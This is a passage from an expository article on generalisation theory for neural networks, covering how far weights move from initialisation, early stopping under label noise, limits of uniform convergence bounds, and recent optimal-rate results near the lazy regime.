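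For generalisation, the displacement matters compared with √n. The convergence proofs instead require the weights to stay in a region where the Jacobian is well behaved. A wide enough network can fit 1,000 random labels without leaving that region, and its relative displacement can be arbitrarily small. Such a path is short enough to prove that training succeeds, but the network has learned nothing about new examples.

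Scaling up a lazy model's output also reduces how far its weights move during training, although the model learns almost the same function. The output's gradients with respect to the weights grow by the same factor, which cancels the effect of the shorter distance on the generalisation bound. Comparing how far different networks move is therefore informative only if their gradients have similar sizes.

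### Stopping before the wrong labels are learned

If wrong labels take longer to fit, stopping early should avoid fitting them. In the two-cluster example with n = 1,000, suppose that 10% of the labels in each cluster are wrong. Under gradient flow on the linear approximation, the error that a whole cluster shares shrinks at a rate of 233, and the rest shrinks at a rate of 0.035. By time 0.02, the shared error has fallen to about 1% of its initial size, and the rest has fallen by less than 0.1%. The network outputs about +0.8 on one cluster and −0.8 on the other, so it classifies every example correctly, including the mislabelled ones. Its parameters have moved about 1.6 from their starting point, whereas fitting the wrong labels too would require a displacement of about 101.

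Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a result of this kind for two-layer networks with smooth activations and squared loss. They assume that the inputs form K small clusters, each with a single true label between −1 and 1, and that different classes have labels at least δ apart. The theorem allows up to a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster to be wrong, which is a quarter for two classes labelled ±1 and 1 in 36 for ten evenly spaced classes.

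The network assigns the true label to every input in the clusters, typically within order K steps. For very tight clusters, its displacement is at most of order √K. The required width is between order K² and order K⁴ when the cluster centres are well separated. It doesn't depend on n, because the network only has to fit the clusters.

They also proved a lower bound on how far the weights must move to fit a wrong label. If two inputs are ε₀ apart and their labels differ by δ, the network's output has to change by δ over a distance of ε₀. When ε₀ is small, a randomly initialised network is much flatter than that, so its weights must move a distance of at least order δ/ε₀ to make it steep enough.

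Li and colleagues assigned random labels to half of the MNIST training images. When they stopped training a four-layer network early, it still predicted the true labels of nearly all of them. When training continued for 200 epochs, the network fitted the wrong labels and its test accuracy fell. Their theory assumes that the Jacobian has a few large singular values and many small ones. They checked this on ResNet-20 with 10,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, and found that only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest.

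This is good evidence that distance from the starting point separates learning from memorising when similar inputs usually share a label, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, which often continues until the network fits every label.

### A good classifier that the bounds cannot certify

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, criticised the kind of bound that their earlier paper had encouraged. They trained a five-layer network on MNIST with a batch size of 1. As the number of training examples, n, grew, test error fell like n^(−0.43), but displacement grew at least as fast as n^0.4. At that rate, ten times as much data lowers displacement/√n by at most 21%, while test error falls by 63%. Two published bounds for deep networks, which also include the norms of the weight matrices, grew at least as fast as n^0.68.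 The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter gave an example in which replacing the ball around the start with a smaller set of functions does not repair such bounds, whichever set is chosen. Each input has a few useful features and D noise features. The useful part is 2yu, where y is the label, ±1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is random, with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes a single gradient step, which adds y times the input to the weights for each training example.

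Consider what the trained classifier does, taking its output times the true label, so that a positive number is a correct answer:

- On a new input, the useful part contributes 4. The noise part contributes a random number with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 if D = 1,000n. Fewer than 1 in 20,000 predictions are wrong.
- On a training input, the weights contain a copy of that input's own noise, which contributes about 32. The total is about 36.
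- On a training input with the sign of its noise reversed, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28, which is wrong.

The classifier therefore gets every example wrong in a copy of its training set with reversed noise. But the noise is symmetric, so this copy was as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound must hold for nearly all possible training sets and every classifier in the chosen set at once, including this classifier paired with the reversed data. Its error there is 100%, and its true error is at most some tiny ε, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε. This remains true even if the chosen set contains only classifiers that gradient descent produces, all with test error below ε.

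The path in this example is a single straight step of length about 6√n. The ratio of its length to √n stays at about 6 as the amount of data grows, even though the classifier generalises almost perfectly.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell steadily with more data. Yet when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

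### Replies and repairs

Nagarajan and Kolter's result rules out uniform convergence as a method of proof in some settings. It applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be from test error in either direction. They also note that it does not rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019) responds by applying the method to a surrogate, a modified classifier that behaves much like the trained one but belongs to a set for which uniform convergence holds. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) studies a linear regression problem in which bounds based on the norm alone cannot show any learning, but a uniform argument succeeds if it covers only the low-norm predictors that fit the training data exactly. This restriction avoids the reversed-noise problem,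 because a classifier that gets the reversed data wrong is excluded when that data is the training set. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the approach to general high-dimensional linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

For neural networks, *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still calls uniform convergence bounds vacuous at practical scale, meaning that they are too large to guarantee anything. There is an exception for networks with one hidden layer. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replace the displacement with

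Σⱼ |vⱼ| ‖wⱼ − wⱼ(0)‖

where vⱼ is the output weight of unit j. This counts a unit's movement only as far as the output uses that unit. For a given displacement and given output weights, it can be smaller than the product of their norms by a factor of up to √m.

They trained networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s on 13,007 images. Their bound stayed below 1 even with 262,144 hidden units and more than 200 million weights. None of the earlier bounds they tested stayed below 1 in every setting. This is progress, but we learn little from a bound just below 1 on a two-class task, where guessing is wrong only half the time.

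Measures based on weights can also change greatly without a similar change in performance. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and computed its path norm, which is similar to Lei and Xie's quantity but measured from zero. With Adam, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm on small training sets from about 0.1 to more than 100,000 and changed how it varied with the amount of data, while the test error barely changed. The path norm therefore cannot be what determines performance, though Lei and Xie's measure may be more stable because it starts from the initial weights.

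### Optimal rates for networks that stay close

Recent proofs give better rates in or near the lazy regime. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (ICLR 2025) replaces uniform convergence with algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network would change if one training example were replaced. If some weights at distance ρ from the start have a small enough training loss, gradient descent stays within order ρ of the start, and the average gap between test and training loss is at most of order ρ²/n. For ρ = 10 and n = 10,000, ρ²/n is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for ρ/√n.

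The theorem allows the distance ρ to grow with the width m, but only in proportion to m^(1/(6D+4)), where D is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the permitted distance requires a network about 1,000 times wider if it has one hidden layer, and about 4 million times wider if it has three. The theorem also requires a smooth activation function, and its bound grows exponentially with depth.

In 2025, Li and colleagues (not the group that studied label noise) removed both restrictions for deep ReLU classifiers. They assume that the network's tangent kernel separates the classes with margin γ, and prove that the test loss is at most of order D⁶/(γ²n) for a network of depth D trained on n examples. Apart from the depth factor, this is the best possible rate. But for D = 10 and γ = 0.1, the bound falls below 1 only with more than 100 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

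Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) study regression with squared loss in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*. Let s > 0 measure how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel, and let q, between 0 and 1, measure the kernel's capacity. If 2s + q > 1, the excess test loss with n training examples is of order n^(−2s/(2s+q)) for both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent. For example, when s = 1 and q = ½, it is of order n^(−0.8).

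| Result | Setting | Width | Bound on test loss, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU, squared loss for training, small starting weights | Polynomial in n and 1/λ₀ | √(yᵀH∞⁻¹y/n) |
| *Sharper Guarantees* | Deep, smooth activation, kernel margin γ | Power of (log n)/γ that grows with D | e^(O(D))/(γ²n) |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Deep ReLU, kernel margin γ | D¹⁶/γ⁸ | D⁶/(γ²n) |
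| Zhou and colleagues | Deep ReLU, regression | Polynomial in n, D and the input dimension | n^(−2s/(2s+q)), above the lowest possible loss |

"Optimal" in these results means that no method can guarantee a faster rate under the same assumptions, which describe how well the starting kernel suits the task. The proofs show that a deep network can match kernel methods, but not why a network would do better than its kernel.

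### Close to the start, with the wrong features

A network can generalise much better than its kernel if its weights move far enough to learn new features. According to *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, learning the exclusive-or task, where only two of the d input coordinates matter, takes on the order of d² examples in the kernel regime. The same paper proves that a two-layer network of constant width with a quadratic activation can learn it from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, in about log d very large steps. For d = 1,000, the network needs roughly a thousand examples and the kernel method roughly a million. The kernel method needs more data because its features give the 998 irrelevant coordinates as much weight as the two that matter.

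In Chizat and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, the widened lazy networks did no worse on test images than on training images, so there was no gap for a distance bound to explain. The standard versions had gaps of more than eight percentage points, yet they were far more accurate on test images. Distance can limit how much worse a lazy network does on new data than on its training data, and it can distinguish true labels from random ones. It cannot explain in general why networks generalise, because a network that travels farther may have a larger gap and still make far fewer mistakes on new data.
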